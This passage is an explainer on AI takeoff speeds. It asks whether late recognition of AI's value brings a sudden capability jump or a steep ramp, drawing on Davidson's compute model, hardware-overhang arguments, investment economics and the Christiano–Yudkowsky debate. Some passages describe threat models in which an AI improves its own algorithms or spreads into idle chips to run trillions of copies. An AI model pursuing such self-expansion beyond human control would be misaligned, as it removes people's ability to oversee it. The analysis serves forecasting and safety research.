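# Does late recognition of AI's value end in a capability jump or a steep catch-up?

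## What counts as a recognition lag, a jump and a ramp

A *recognition lag* is the time between artificial intelligence (AI) becoming worth a much larger investment and the main actors (developers, investors and governments) acting on it. They may then spend heavily to catch up, and forecasters disagree about how that spending would affect the best AI systems. These systems might improve in one sudden step, a *jump*, or rise steeply through the levels in between, a *ramp*. Most of the money might also go into more competitors and wider use, while the best system improves at about its old pace.

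A lag can arise when the first evidence of value is technical and the people who control large budgets do not believe it. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, in a paper that Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* as meeting "no fanfare and much scoffing". Spending surged only after OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. John Dinsdale of the research firm SRG told CIO Dive that the big data-centre operators' capital spending and the capacity they add each quarter have both ballooned since then.

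The length of that lag depends on whether GPT-3 already justified far larger budgets in 2020. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay from July of that year, argued that it did. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects. The essay forecast that Google, Facebook and others would start projects a hundred times larger within months, but they did not. A sceptic can read the delay as prudence, since nobody tested a billion-dollar model in 2020 and the essay listed obstacles that might have made one fail, such as the difficulty of linking 500,000 chips together.

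### Training runs, effective compute and slack

Developers produce a model in a *training run*, a single long computation that adjusts the model to a huge body of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the stage that uses most of the data and computing power takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

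The same chips yield a stronger model when researchers find better training methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) treats one algorithm as twice as good as another if it reaches the same test result with half the computing power, or *compute*. *Effective compute* is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a developer who doubles both has four times as much effective compute. Using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a nearly threefold gain each year. This estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training stage, such as fine-tuning.

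*Slack*, which much of the literature calls an *overhang*, means resources that developers could already use to build stronger AI but do not. It includes chips busy with other work and known methods that nobody has tried at full scale. Unspent money is a weaker kind of slack, because it helps only if developers can buy what they need. By the figures in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, GPT-3 took about 1% of what the chip company Nvidia sold to data centres in a single quarter, so several companies attempting a hundredfold increase at once could have exhausted the supply.

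Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* describes a possible historical case of slack. Compute in the largest training runs grew faster before about 2018 than after. One explanation is that experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small compared with the available hardware, and developers caught up quickly once they saw that bigger runs gave better results. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed to about 4x a year. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

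The existence of large slack needs explaining. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, argues in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that if extra hardware were a cheap way to get much better systems, developers would probably already be using a great deal of it. A recognition lag is one possible explanation, since people do not exploit an opportunity they have not noticed or do not believe in.

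### Spending, frontier capability and diffusion

Recognition can raise spending without raising much else. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Those firms can use the data centres to train new models or to run existing ones for customers, so the total can't be used to work out how much went into improving the best model.

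*Frontier capability* is what the best AI system can do at a given time. Epoch AI tracks it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score per model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced that month. Because the faster pace began with a new method, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, it is poor evidence of what spending does by itself.

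*Diffusion* is the spread of an existing capability to more developers, firms and users, and the number of competitors grows with it. It can speed up while the frontier stands still. In *distillation*, for instance, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because the stronger model has to exist first, but can make advanced capabilities spread faster. The gap between leaders and followers is one measure of diffusion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

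Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* separates capability from its effects in a similar way, and calls the moment of recognition *wake-up*. Davidson guesses that about three years will pass between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He expects deployment to take about ten years to grow from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks, provided that developers keep the systems aligned with human aims. His reasons include the slow adoption of earlier technologies and resistance from workers whose jobs are at stake.

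### Sizing a jump in years of past progress

AI Impacts defines a technological *discontinuity*, or jump, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict. The size of the jump is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. In 2007, the record of the best chess programs jumped by a bit over five years of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare, though AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten advances that were each equal to more than a century of earlier progress.

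Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on the choice of measure and on how one extends the old trend, which AI Impacts leaves to judgement. The group also excludes measures that start from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a new model would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters of that model.

For a quantity that grows by a steady factor each year, the method reduces to a short formula:

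years of progress = log(size of the increase) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

Training compute has grown steadily enough for this. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. Epoch AI also checked how well such a trend would have predicted GPT-4. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4 times a year from there gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and 5 times a year gives 3 × 10^25. GPT-4's estimated compute is between the two, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

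Suppose the main actors recognize AI's value and build a model with a hundred times the compute of the largest run so far. Each GPT release before GPT-5 was roughly that much larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If the whole increase arrives in one run, before the trend moves, the jump is log 100 ÷ log 5, or about 2.9 years.

If the hundredfold increase takes two years to arrive, compute would have grown 5 × 5 = 25 times in that time on the old trend. The developers end up with 4 times as much compute as on that trend, which puts them about 0.9 years ahead. If the increase takes three years, compute would have grown 125 times on the old trend, so the developers end up slightly behind it.

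| Time to deliver 100 times the compute | Old trend over the same time | Compute relative to trend | Lead, compute only | Lead, if algorithms also improve 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once, in one run | 1 times | 100 times | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| One year | 5 times | 20 times | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Two years | 25 times | 4 times | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| Three years | 125 times | 0.8 times | 0.1 years behind | 0.1 years behind |

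Measured by compute alone, each year of delivery time shortens the lead by a year. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, not far short of the hundredfold increase in the example, but it was not a jump in compute because it came 34 months later.

The last column also counts algorithmic progress, which made a typical past year's improvement larger than the compute trend alone suggests. If algorithms improve threefold a year while compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A hundredfold step in compute then equals about 1.7 years of progress (log 100 ÷ log 15).

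The second figure is uncertain. The confidence interval that Ho and colleagues give for algorithmic progress puts it anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1 years. Later papers use other data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, which gives 1.6 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6 times a year, which gives 1.4 years, but its range runs from no gain to 50 times a year, which makes the hundredfold step worth anywhere from 2.9 to 0.8 years.

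Compute and algorithms may not multiply so neatly. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that better algorithms help far more at large scale. At only 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency just 20-fold, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. If so, a sudden hundredfold increase in compute might also make existing algorithms more effective, and the jump would be somewhat larger than the formula implies.

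A jump in frontier capability has to be measured by what models can do, because effective compute is only an input. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a model's capability score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. On average, a hundredfold increase with unchanged algorithms adds about 0.77 units. The frontier has gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, so the hundredfold increase is worth about 1.4 years of progress. That average comes from only three families of LLaMA models, which individually give answers from 1.0 to 1.7 years. Even a hundredfold increase made all at once would thus be a smaller jump, counted in years, than the one in chess in 2007.

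### Continuous does not mean slow

A ramp passes through the levels in between, but it can do so quickly or slowly. In the one-year row of the table, for example, developers might release twelve models, one a month, each with about 1.5 times the compute of the one before. Each release would equal less than three months of growth in compute at the old trend, and none would count as a jump on AI Impacts' definition. But at the end of the year the largest run would be 20 times above trend.

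Davidson's model assumes continuous progress, but he still gives about a 15% chance that AI will go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in less than a year. He thinks effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year during that transition and could grow 100-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a path to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. AI Impacts similarly concedes that if AI speeds up AI research, each step would be only a little faster than the last, so there would strictly be no discontinuity, but a quick enough sequence of steps would look much like one to the people living through it.

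Observers can measure intermediate models while capabilities are still rising. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a statistical test usually detected a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in, on average, 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed.

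## The case for a jump: redirecting chips that already exist

A hundredfold larger training run puts its developer well ahead of the trend only if it happens quickly, and making new chips is slow. The best argument for a jump is that developers could use chips that already exist. The world's chips serve web customers, render video games and run many small experiments, and the largest training run may use only a small fraction of them. Developers who suddenly see how much a bigger run is worth can outbid the other users, giving the largest model many times more compute without any new chips.

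### Davidson's wake-up model

Davidson built this mechanism into his 2023 model of wake-up. He thought that AI systems well short of human ability could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, while investment in AI software and hardware was in the tens of billions. He expected governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies to notice the difference by the time AI was producing value on that scale at the latest, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations. In his simulations, wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020.

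After wake-up, he assumes, buyers will pay whatever it takes, and the supply of chips becomes the constraint. His full *Takeoff speeds report* splits the compute behind the biggest model into two factors:

compute for the largest run = global compute × share of it given to that run

Global compute grows only as fast as the industry can design and make chips, and Davidson guesses that the number of chips would double about every three years. But the share of compute used for AI can rise without new factories.

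To estimate how far it could rise, Davidson used figures from Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, who spent about ten hours on them. If all the world's discrete graphics chips (separate chips, not the graphics units built into laptops) had run nonstop for a year, they would have performed about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Adding the built-in units doubles the total. Adding ordinary processors, including those in phones, brings it to about 2 × 10^29. Davidson warns that these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

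Davidson puts the realistic ceiling for one training run at about 10% of a year's global compute, which a developer could reach by using 30% of the world's chips for four months. He calls this "somewhat aggressive" but argues that developers would have strong economic reasons to pool chips in very large runs. He adds that future systems may keep learning while people use them, so chips serving customers could also help train the model.

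Ten per cent of Lohn's totals is 2 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest public training run in July 2022, which Davidson took to be Google's language model PaLM, used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or one ten-thousandth of what the discrete graphics chips alone could do in a year. Training runs could therefore have grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or 3 to 4 orders of magnitude.

Davidson expected that room to shrink by 2030. He expected global compute to grow about fivefold by then, while spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold, from roughly $10 million to $4 billion. The run would grow by a factor about 80 times larger than the stock of chips would, which would remove nearly two orders of magnitude of room and leave 1 to 2. In his forecasts he assumes 1 to 3 orders of magnitude after wake-up, with the higher values for cases where AI becomes very capable before 2030. Grok 4's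 training run was about 250 times the size of PaLM's, so developers have already used much of the room that existed in 2022, although the stock of chips has grown too.

Ordinary growth in training runs therefore uses up the reserve of chips that a jump would need. Late recognition leaves a large reserve only if developers have kept their biggest runs small in the meantime. If they already spend heavily on training while governments and other investors doubt the technology, recognition can come late and the reserve can still be modest.

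### How fast the share could rise

*Takeoff speeds report* starts with the period from 2012 to 2018, when the compute in the largest training runs rose about 300,000-fold. After subtracting the growth due to cheaper computing and a larger total number of chips, Davidson estimates that the share of AI chips in the largest run grew tenfold every 18 months. At that pace, developers would reach the ceiling within a few years of wake-up.

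He expects the next increase in the share to be harder, because engineers have to split one computation efficiently across many more chips than before and chipmakers have to switch production from other chips to AI chips. His "wild guess" is that the share will rise tenfold every two years or so. He also finds it conceivable that a sufficient effort could raise it a hundredfold in one year, or that a tenfold rise would take four years.

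Davidson's figures for this pace do not all agree. He uses continuous growth rates, where 100% multiplies a quantity by about 2.7 in a year. The guess of a tenfold rise every two years corresponds to 110%, or a tripling each year. But the overview at the start of the same chapter gives 75%, which only slightly more than doubles the share each year. The public summary gives "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but a continuous rate of 72% would only about double the share each year.

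His totals use the lower rate for the share, 75%. Adding 22% for the number of chips gives 97% for spending on the largest run. With about 25% for better chips and 31% for better algorithms, effective compute grows at roughly 153%, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the figure in his summary. Using 110% for the share would have given 0.8. The stray "3X" may describe total spending on the run, since a rate of 97% means multiplying it by 2.6 each year.

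| Continuous growth rate of the share | Multiple per year | Time for a tenfold rise | Time for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (Davidson's slow case) | 1.7 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 75% (used in his totals) | 2.1 | 3.1 years | 6.1 years |
| 110% (best guess in his text) | 3.0 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 150% (his estimate for 2012–2018) | 4.5 | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 450% (his fast case) | 90 | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |

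Growth of 110% a year instead of 75% shortens the climb by a year for each factor of ten, but neither rate produces a jump from today's trend. Once more and better chips are included, the compute in the largest run would grow 3.4 to 4.8 times a year, which is below the fivefold annual growth since 2020. Davidson's wake-up looks dramatic in his own model partly because he assumes that the largest run grows no faster than global compute from 2030 until wake-up, so tripling its share each year is a sharp acceleration. If the largest run is already growing quickly, only something close to his fast case stands out.

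### One buyer and a hundredfold run

*Takeoff speeds report* describes a concrete version of the fast case, in which one large actor makes a deal with Nvidia, or with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, to buy most of its output for a year. The buyer then trains a model 100 times larger than any before it.

Davidson assumed that the world's stock of chips equals two years of production, so on the 2022 figures one year's discrete graphics chips could perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year. Half of them, running for four months, could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, some 800 times as much as PaLM's training run. The buyer could waste most of that capacity and still reach a hundredfold increase. By 2030, on his projections, the same deal would give only about a tenfold increase, because the largest training run would have grown much faster than the industry. The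 scenario therefore fits a world in which people recognize AI's value while training runs are still small.

How much a hundredfold run would achieve depends on what Davidson calls the *effective FLOP gap*, which is the extra effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks, compared with one that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. If the gap is 2 orders of magnitude or less, the single buyer could cross it with one purchase. There would then be little between AI that matters a great deal to the economy and AI that can replace any office worker. If the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, the same run would cover 2 of them.

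The evidence is mixed on how much more training compute AI would need to go from doing few jobs to doing nearly all of them. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, counting better algorithms, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Human brains suggest a smaller gap. Studies link a 10% larger brain to about 4.5 extra IQ points, and Davidson extrapolates "heroically", as he puts it, that a brain ten times larger would be worth 110 points or more, which might be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training compute, so this estimate puts the gap at 2 orders of magnitude.

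Davidson trusts the brain comparison less, because people who are weak at one mental task tend to be weak at others, while AI is already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. He thinks a gap below 2 would fit badly with how AI abilities have grown with scale so far. The single-buyer scenario thus works only if the gap is at the bottom of his likely range and the share is just starting to rise.

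These two conditions tend to occur together, so the scenario is less of a coincidence than it seems. If powerful AI is easy to build, the gap must be small, because the total distance left is small. Developers would also start to cross it early, while the largest training run still used a tiny share of the world's chips. When Davidson lowered his median estimate of the compute needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks from about 10^36 FLOP to 10^31, the median time in his simulations for AI to go from doing 20% of tasks to 100% fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and one run in ten then took half a year or less. He attributes most of the transitions shorter than a year to a small gap combined with plenty of room to raise the share of chips used, along with the chance that AI will already be doing much of the research.

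Developers could therefore prevent a sudden climb by making their largest runs bigger beforehand, leaving little slack when AI became powerful. Davidson mentions the idea but does not endorse it, since larger runs today might trigger wake-up and shorten the time left for safety research.

### Smooth inputs and abrupt abilities

If ability keeps rising with compute as it has on benchmarks so far, even a single-buyer run equals at most about three years of past progress. A larger jump requires ability to rise faster with compute at some point than it has recently. Davidson assumes it won't, though he gives about a 6% chance to an advance near human level that would equal more than ten years of earlier progress.

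Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with present methods would probably kill everyone, think such steepness is likely. An online supplement to their book, *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, disputes the idea that developers can keep change gradual by always using much of the world's compute. It points to the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which each generation differed little from the one before, but the change was too fast on an evolutionary scale for other animals to adapt. The move from pre-industrial to industrial society was faster still.

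The same page describes two ways AI might cross such a threshold. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power to run might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and soon a thousand faster copies could run on the same hardware. There is a lot of room for improvement, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. Alternatively, training might take nearly all the chips while running the finished model takes far fewer, so when training ends, those chips would be free to run many copies.

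On Davidson's numbers, this second effect could be large. If training takes 10^36 FLOP, his median guess, and lasts four months, or about 10^7 seconds, the chips must perform 10^29 FLOP per second. If one copy of the finished system needs 10^16 FLOP per second, the same chips can run 10^13 copies, or ten trillion. Davidson reaches the same total and uses it to argue that developers might not need the full training run, because a weaker model running on that much computing power could do the same work earlier. In that case, the freed chips make powerful AI arrive earlier and more gradually, which weakens the threshold argument.

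Smooth gains in accuracy can also produce a sharp change in usefulness. Suppose an AI must get all 100 steps of a job right. A model that is right 99% of the time on each step finishes the job 37% of the time. A model that is only 0.9 percentage points more accurate on each step, at 99.9%, finishes it 90% of the time. An employer might find the first model useless and the second worth hiring.

In the board game Go, about 2,800 points on the Elo rating scale separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the program AlphaGo, so 4 to 9 doublings would cover that gap. Going from just below professional strength to the top takes only about half as many doublings, or roughly 3 to 30 times the compute. A training run with 100 times the compute would have taken a program from just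 below professional strength past every human professional in one step. But Go is one game, and an economy contains many different tasks that AI will master at different times.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the threshold. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had claimed that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI there will probably be a slightly worse one that already transforms the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepted that a precursor will nearly always exist but denied that it must have nearly the same effect. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it sustained a chain reaction but produced almost nothing. He also argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10% of their impact on the environment.

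Christiano's explanation for the chimpanzees was that evolution had not selected them for usefulness. Engineers optimize AI for usefulness at every stage, and qualities that people deliberately optimize tend to improve steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that a small change in design can bring a wide range of abilities at once, because a fairly small number of genetic changes turned a creature good at chimpanzee tasks into one that could eventually build reactors.

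AI progress in the 2010s and early 2020s gives some evidence about whether development will pass through such a place. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, scores rise steadily with compute, as one would expect on Christiano's view. This is not conclusive, because a benchmark score can rise regularly while usefulness jumps, as in the example of the 100-step job, and because the thresholds that concern Yudkowsky may lie above the range tested so far. Davidson also gives some weight to the chimpanzee comparison, which he thinks corresponds to a factor of only 10 to 100 in training compute, but he trusts it less than the evidence from AI systems.

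### The older overhang argument and the weaker system that comes first

The idea that idle hardware could make progress sudden is older than the current AI boom. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what happens if software is the harder part of building human-level AI. Hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas, so whoever finds them can immediately apply them to far more computing power than the first system needs. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), concludes that human-level AI would probably bring slower and more predictable change if it arrived early than if it arrived late.

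AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* argues that as soon as one powerful AI system exists, many probably do, because the chips to run copies are already there. This might amplify the impact of human-level AI. In a recognition lag, the software may already exist, but people don't yet believe a bigger run is worth paying for. In both cases, developers suddenly have a reason to use a large stock of existing chips.

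The main objection to both is that a weaker system would use the idle chips first. For any AI that becomes powerful by using them, someone could have built a slightly earlier, less capable one with somewhat worse algorithms or less training data, and before that an even less capable one, each using the same chips. Each system in this series uses up some of the idle chips, so the capability of the best AI rises in steps instead of one jump.

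The objection fails if a single insight unlocks the reserve. Systems built before the insight cannot make good use of the extra chips, but the first one built after it can use them all and is already far ahead of its predecessors, with no intermediate system between them. Some modellers of AI progress think slack alone is not enough to cause a jump, since developers may use it up gradually as they approach human-level AI. But they think that if a jump happens for some other reason, slack makes it much larger, because the new system can expand into the idle chips immediately.

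Late recognition could cause a jump if a change in belief can have the same effect as an insight. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky suggests that it can. A slightly worse AI may well exist, but its results may not be the ones that persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling up. In that case nobody spends heavily on the weaker system, the chips remain available for its successor, and the first wave of money goes to the better system. This is the most direct link between late recognition and a jump, but it requires the people with large budgets to change their minds at about the same time. If the boldest investors move a year before the rest, their tenfold run comes first, and its results help persuade the others.

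The single-buyer scenario avoids that problem because it takes only one decision. Even so, the buyer has a reason to train a model of intermediate size first. Suppose the chips arrive evenly over the year. After about five weeks the buyer has a tenth of them, and four months of training on that tenth would produce a model ten times larger than the previous record. It would be ready in the sixth month, while the hundredfold model would not be ready before the sixteenth. A cautious buyer would want the smaller model first, to find faults before committing all the chips to one run. If the buyer kept the tenfold model private, outsiders would see one hundredfold step instead of two tenfold ones. They would probably suspect something before then, since the chipmaker's other customers would have their orders delayed for months.

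## The case for a ramp: spending that meets slow supply

Someone who buys a year's output of chips has good reason to train a medium-sized model before a giant one. Paul Christiano expects the whole industry to build up gradually too, because AI can earn money before it is very powerful. Developers sell it, the revenue attracts investors, and competitors copy what works. By the time anyone can build very powerful AI, many firms will already be spending heavily, so late recognition of its value would add less new spending. If recognition does come late, spending can rise faster than the supply of chips, data centres and power plants.

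### Useful AI earns money first

Christiano uses this argument to forecast the growth of the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so people would see several years of very fast growth before the most extreme phase began. He still gives about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff with little warning.

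The forecast assumes that firms don't ignore large, obvious gains for long. The same summary illustrates the alternative with an imaginary company that keeps designing better products but has no sales department. When the chief executive notices and hires salespeople, sales go from near zero to millions of units overnight. Sales can jump like this only because the company overlooked an obvious source of profit for years.

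A recognition lag is an oversight of this kind, so Christiano's argument fails if the whole industry can make the same oversight at once. Competition makes that less likely, because one firm that notices can start earning, and the others can see from its earnings what they missed. The nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4 are a partial counterexample, since several companies could have paid for a much larger training run sooner.

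Yudkowsky replied that useful AI may not earn much. Governments can take years to approve self-driving cars, for instance, while nobody needs approval to build a dangerous AI in a data centre. If regulators keep useful systems off the market, investors don't see the revenue that is supposed to alert them to AI's value. This objection applies better to cars and medicine than to chatbots and coding tools, which developers have sold without waiting for such approval.

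Christiano later proposed AI revenue as a test of whether takeoff will be gradual or sudden. If he is right that it will be gradual, general-purpose AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI can double the world's output every year. People who expect a sudden takeoff think the figure will be smaller, and he guessed that they should spread their bets evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between $10 million and $10 trillion, a range of six factors of ten. Revenue of $1 billion, his guess for 2023, would rule out the lowest two, and so a third of the sudden-takeoff scenarios, which would shift the odds towards a gradual takeoff by a factor of 1.5. Revenue of $100 billion would rule out two thirds of the scenarios and bring the total shift to a factor of 3.

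One critic answered that people who expect a sudden takeoff never made this prediction. If language models are not the kind of system that will become very powerful, expecting a sudden takeoff implies nothing about their revenue. The translation industry alone takes in about $60 billion a year, so weak AI was always likely to earn at least $1 billion. Christiano replied that if such systems transform the economy first, the takeoff is gradual, whatever one calls them. The critic's argument is reasonable for the first few billion dollars of revenue, but it is harder to apply to hundreds of billions.

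Revenue is more relevant to whether investors recognize AI's value than to the wider debate. Investors watch it, and each increase gives them a reason to spend more before the next model arrives. If revenue grows steadily, a large gap between AI's value and spending on it is hard to sustain.

### Spending can leap but installed compute cannot

A firm can multiply its spending, which is a flow, by signing contracts, but installed AI compute is a stock that changes only as chips arrive and old ones wear out. Economists connect the two through *adjustment costs*, the extra cost of expanding quickly instead of slowly. According to Groth's *Lecture notes in macroeconomics* (2015), halving the time a firm takes to finish an installation project more than doubles its installation costs, because the firm makes more mistakes and has more trouble reorganizing its work.

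The simplest version, which the Reserve Bank of Australia's *A Note on Aggregate Investment in Australia* uses, makes the extra cost grow with the square of the amount installed. Let K be the capacity a firm already has, valued at its normal purchase price, and I the new capacity it installs in a year. The firm's bill for the year is

I + (φ/2) × I²/K

where φ (phi) measures how expensive it is to hurry. The benefit depends on q, which Reed College's *Investment with Adjustment Costs* defines as the value of installed capital relative to capital "on the shelf". If q is 1.5, a working data centre is worth 1.5 times what its parts cost. One more unit of capacity brings in q and costs 1 + φ × I/K, so the firm expands until the two are equal, which gives

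I/K = (q − 1)/φ

Suppose φ is 2 and q is 1.5. The firm installs new capacity equal to 25% of its stock each year. If 25% of the stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year, the stock stays the same size. When the owners see what AI is worth, q rises to 4 and the installation rate immediately jumps to 150% of the stock a year, six times what it was. Annual spending rises twelvefold, from about 31% of the value of the stock to 375%, because each new unit also costs twice as much on average. The day after wake-up, the firm still has almost exactly the same number of chips as the day before.

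| Time | Yearly installation rate | Installed compute (1 = at wake-up) |
|---|---|---|
| Day before wake-up | 25% | 1.0 |
| Day after wake-up | 150% | 1.0 |
| One month later | 150% | 1.1 |
| Six months later | 150% | 1.9 |
| One year later | 150% | 3.5 |

The stock of installed compute suddenly starts growing much faster, but it rises without a break. Spending immediately increases by twelve times its starting level, so anyone who judged AI progress by spending alone would see a jump.

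The table assumes that q stays at 4. In practice, q falls as firms add capacity, because one more data centre is worth less when there are already many. Investment then slows as the capital stock approaches its new desired size. Groth reports in the 2016 edition of the notes that some studies find firms close only about a third of the gap between their current and desired capital within a year. At that pace, closing 70% of the gap would take three years.

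The result also depends heavily on the adjustment cost, φ. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that a large adjustment cost spreads the response to a shock over several periods. If φ is 6 instead of 2, the same rise in q to 4 lifts the installation rate only to 50%, and the stock grows by about 28% in the first year. Nobody has a reliable estimate of φ for AI chips. In the formula, new capacity also starts arriving on the first day, but a large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, so the real curve would bend later.

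This derivation covers only the total stock of chips. The share that one training run uses can still rise suddenly, as in Davidson's wake-up model, so slow supply alone doesn't rule out a jump in the size of the largest run.

The room for such a jump shrinks as the share of chips given to training rises. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but that leading developers could keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving more of their chips to training. To do that, a developer whose stock grew at OpenAI's rate would have to raise the share about 2.3-fold each year. Starting at 10%, it would reach 52% after two years and could not double the share again. Once the share could rise no further, the largest run could grow no faster than the stock unless training runs got longer.

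### Why investors scale in steps

Even investors who believe bigger models are better don't know how much money those models will make. If a developer builds a thousand times more compute and the returns disappoint, it could lose the whole investment. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, the data centre where xAI trains its Grok models, cost nearly $10 billion, so a cluster a thousand times larger would cost about $10 trillion. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

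Epoch AI therefore expects investors to scale up about tenfold at a time, with developers releasing products after each step to see what they earn. Suppose a developer goes from a $10 billion cluster to $100 billion, then $1 trillion, then $10 trillion. If customers won't pay for the products released after the first step, the developer has lost $100 billion instead of $10 trillion.

Whether this produces a ramp steeper than the old trend depends on how long each step takes. On the old trend, training compute grows fivefold a year, or tenfold every 17 months. If investors need two years to build a tenfold larger cluster, train a model on it and see the returns, growth averages only 3.2 times a year, slower than the old trend. But a developer's total stock of compute has grown more slowly than the compute used in its training runs. OpenAI's stock has grown 2.2 times a year, which means a tenfold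 increase takes almost three years, so a tenfold step every two years would still be faster.

Epoch AI expects the steps to get longer, because each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the lead time. It estimates that OpenAI's growth rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but that longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. A developer can therefore recognize AI's full value and still build more slowly than the earlier trend.

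The wait could be shorter if tests of AI systems became good predictors of economic value, because investors might then not need to see revenue. Governments could also shorten it by paying for several steps at once, and stepwise investment is least likely in this case. Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project", named after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and notes that xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes one or two years. A government programme would still risk building too much, but taxpayers would bear that risk, and they might accept it for military reasons.

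### How high the ramp could go

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, built to study how much the world should invest in AI if everyone saw its value clearly. The first part of the model turns money into effective compute and divides it between training new AI systems and running existing ones. The second translates effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The third calculates how much the economy produces with human and AI workers, and some of that output pays for more compute. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest over time to maximize the total value of people's consumption, counting later consumption for less.

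GATE treats installed compute as a stock, as in the derivation above. The stock loses 30% a year, and rapid expansion costs extra. In GATE the cost rises more steeply than the square of the amount installed, because chipmakers need specialized equipment and take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build a factory. GATE's cost formula has an exponent χ (chi) in place of the square. If φ again stands for the cost of hurrying, the best installation rate is

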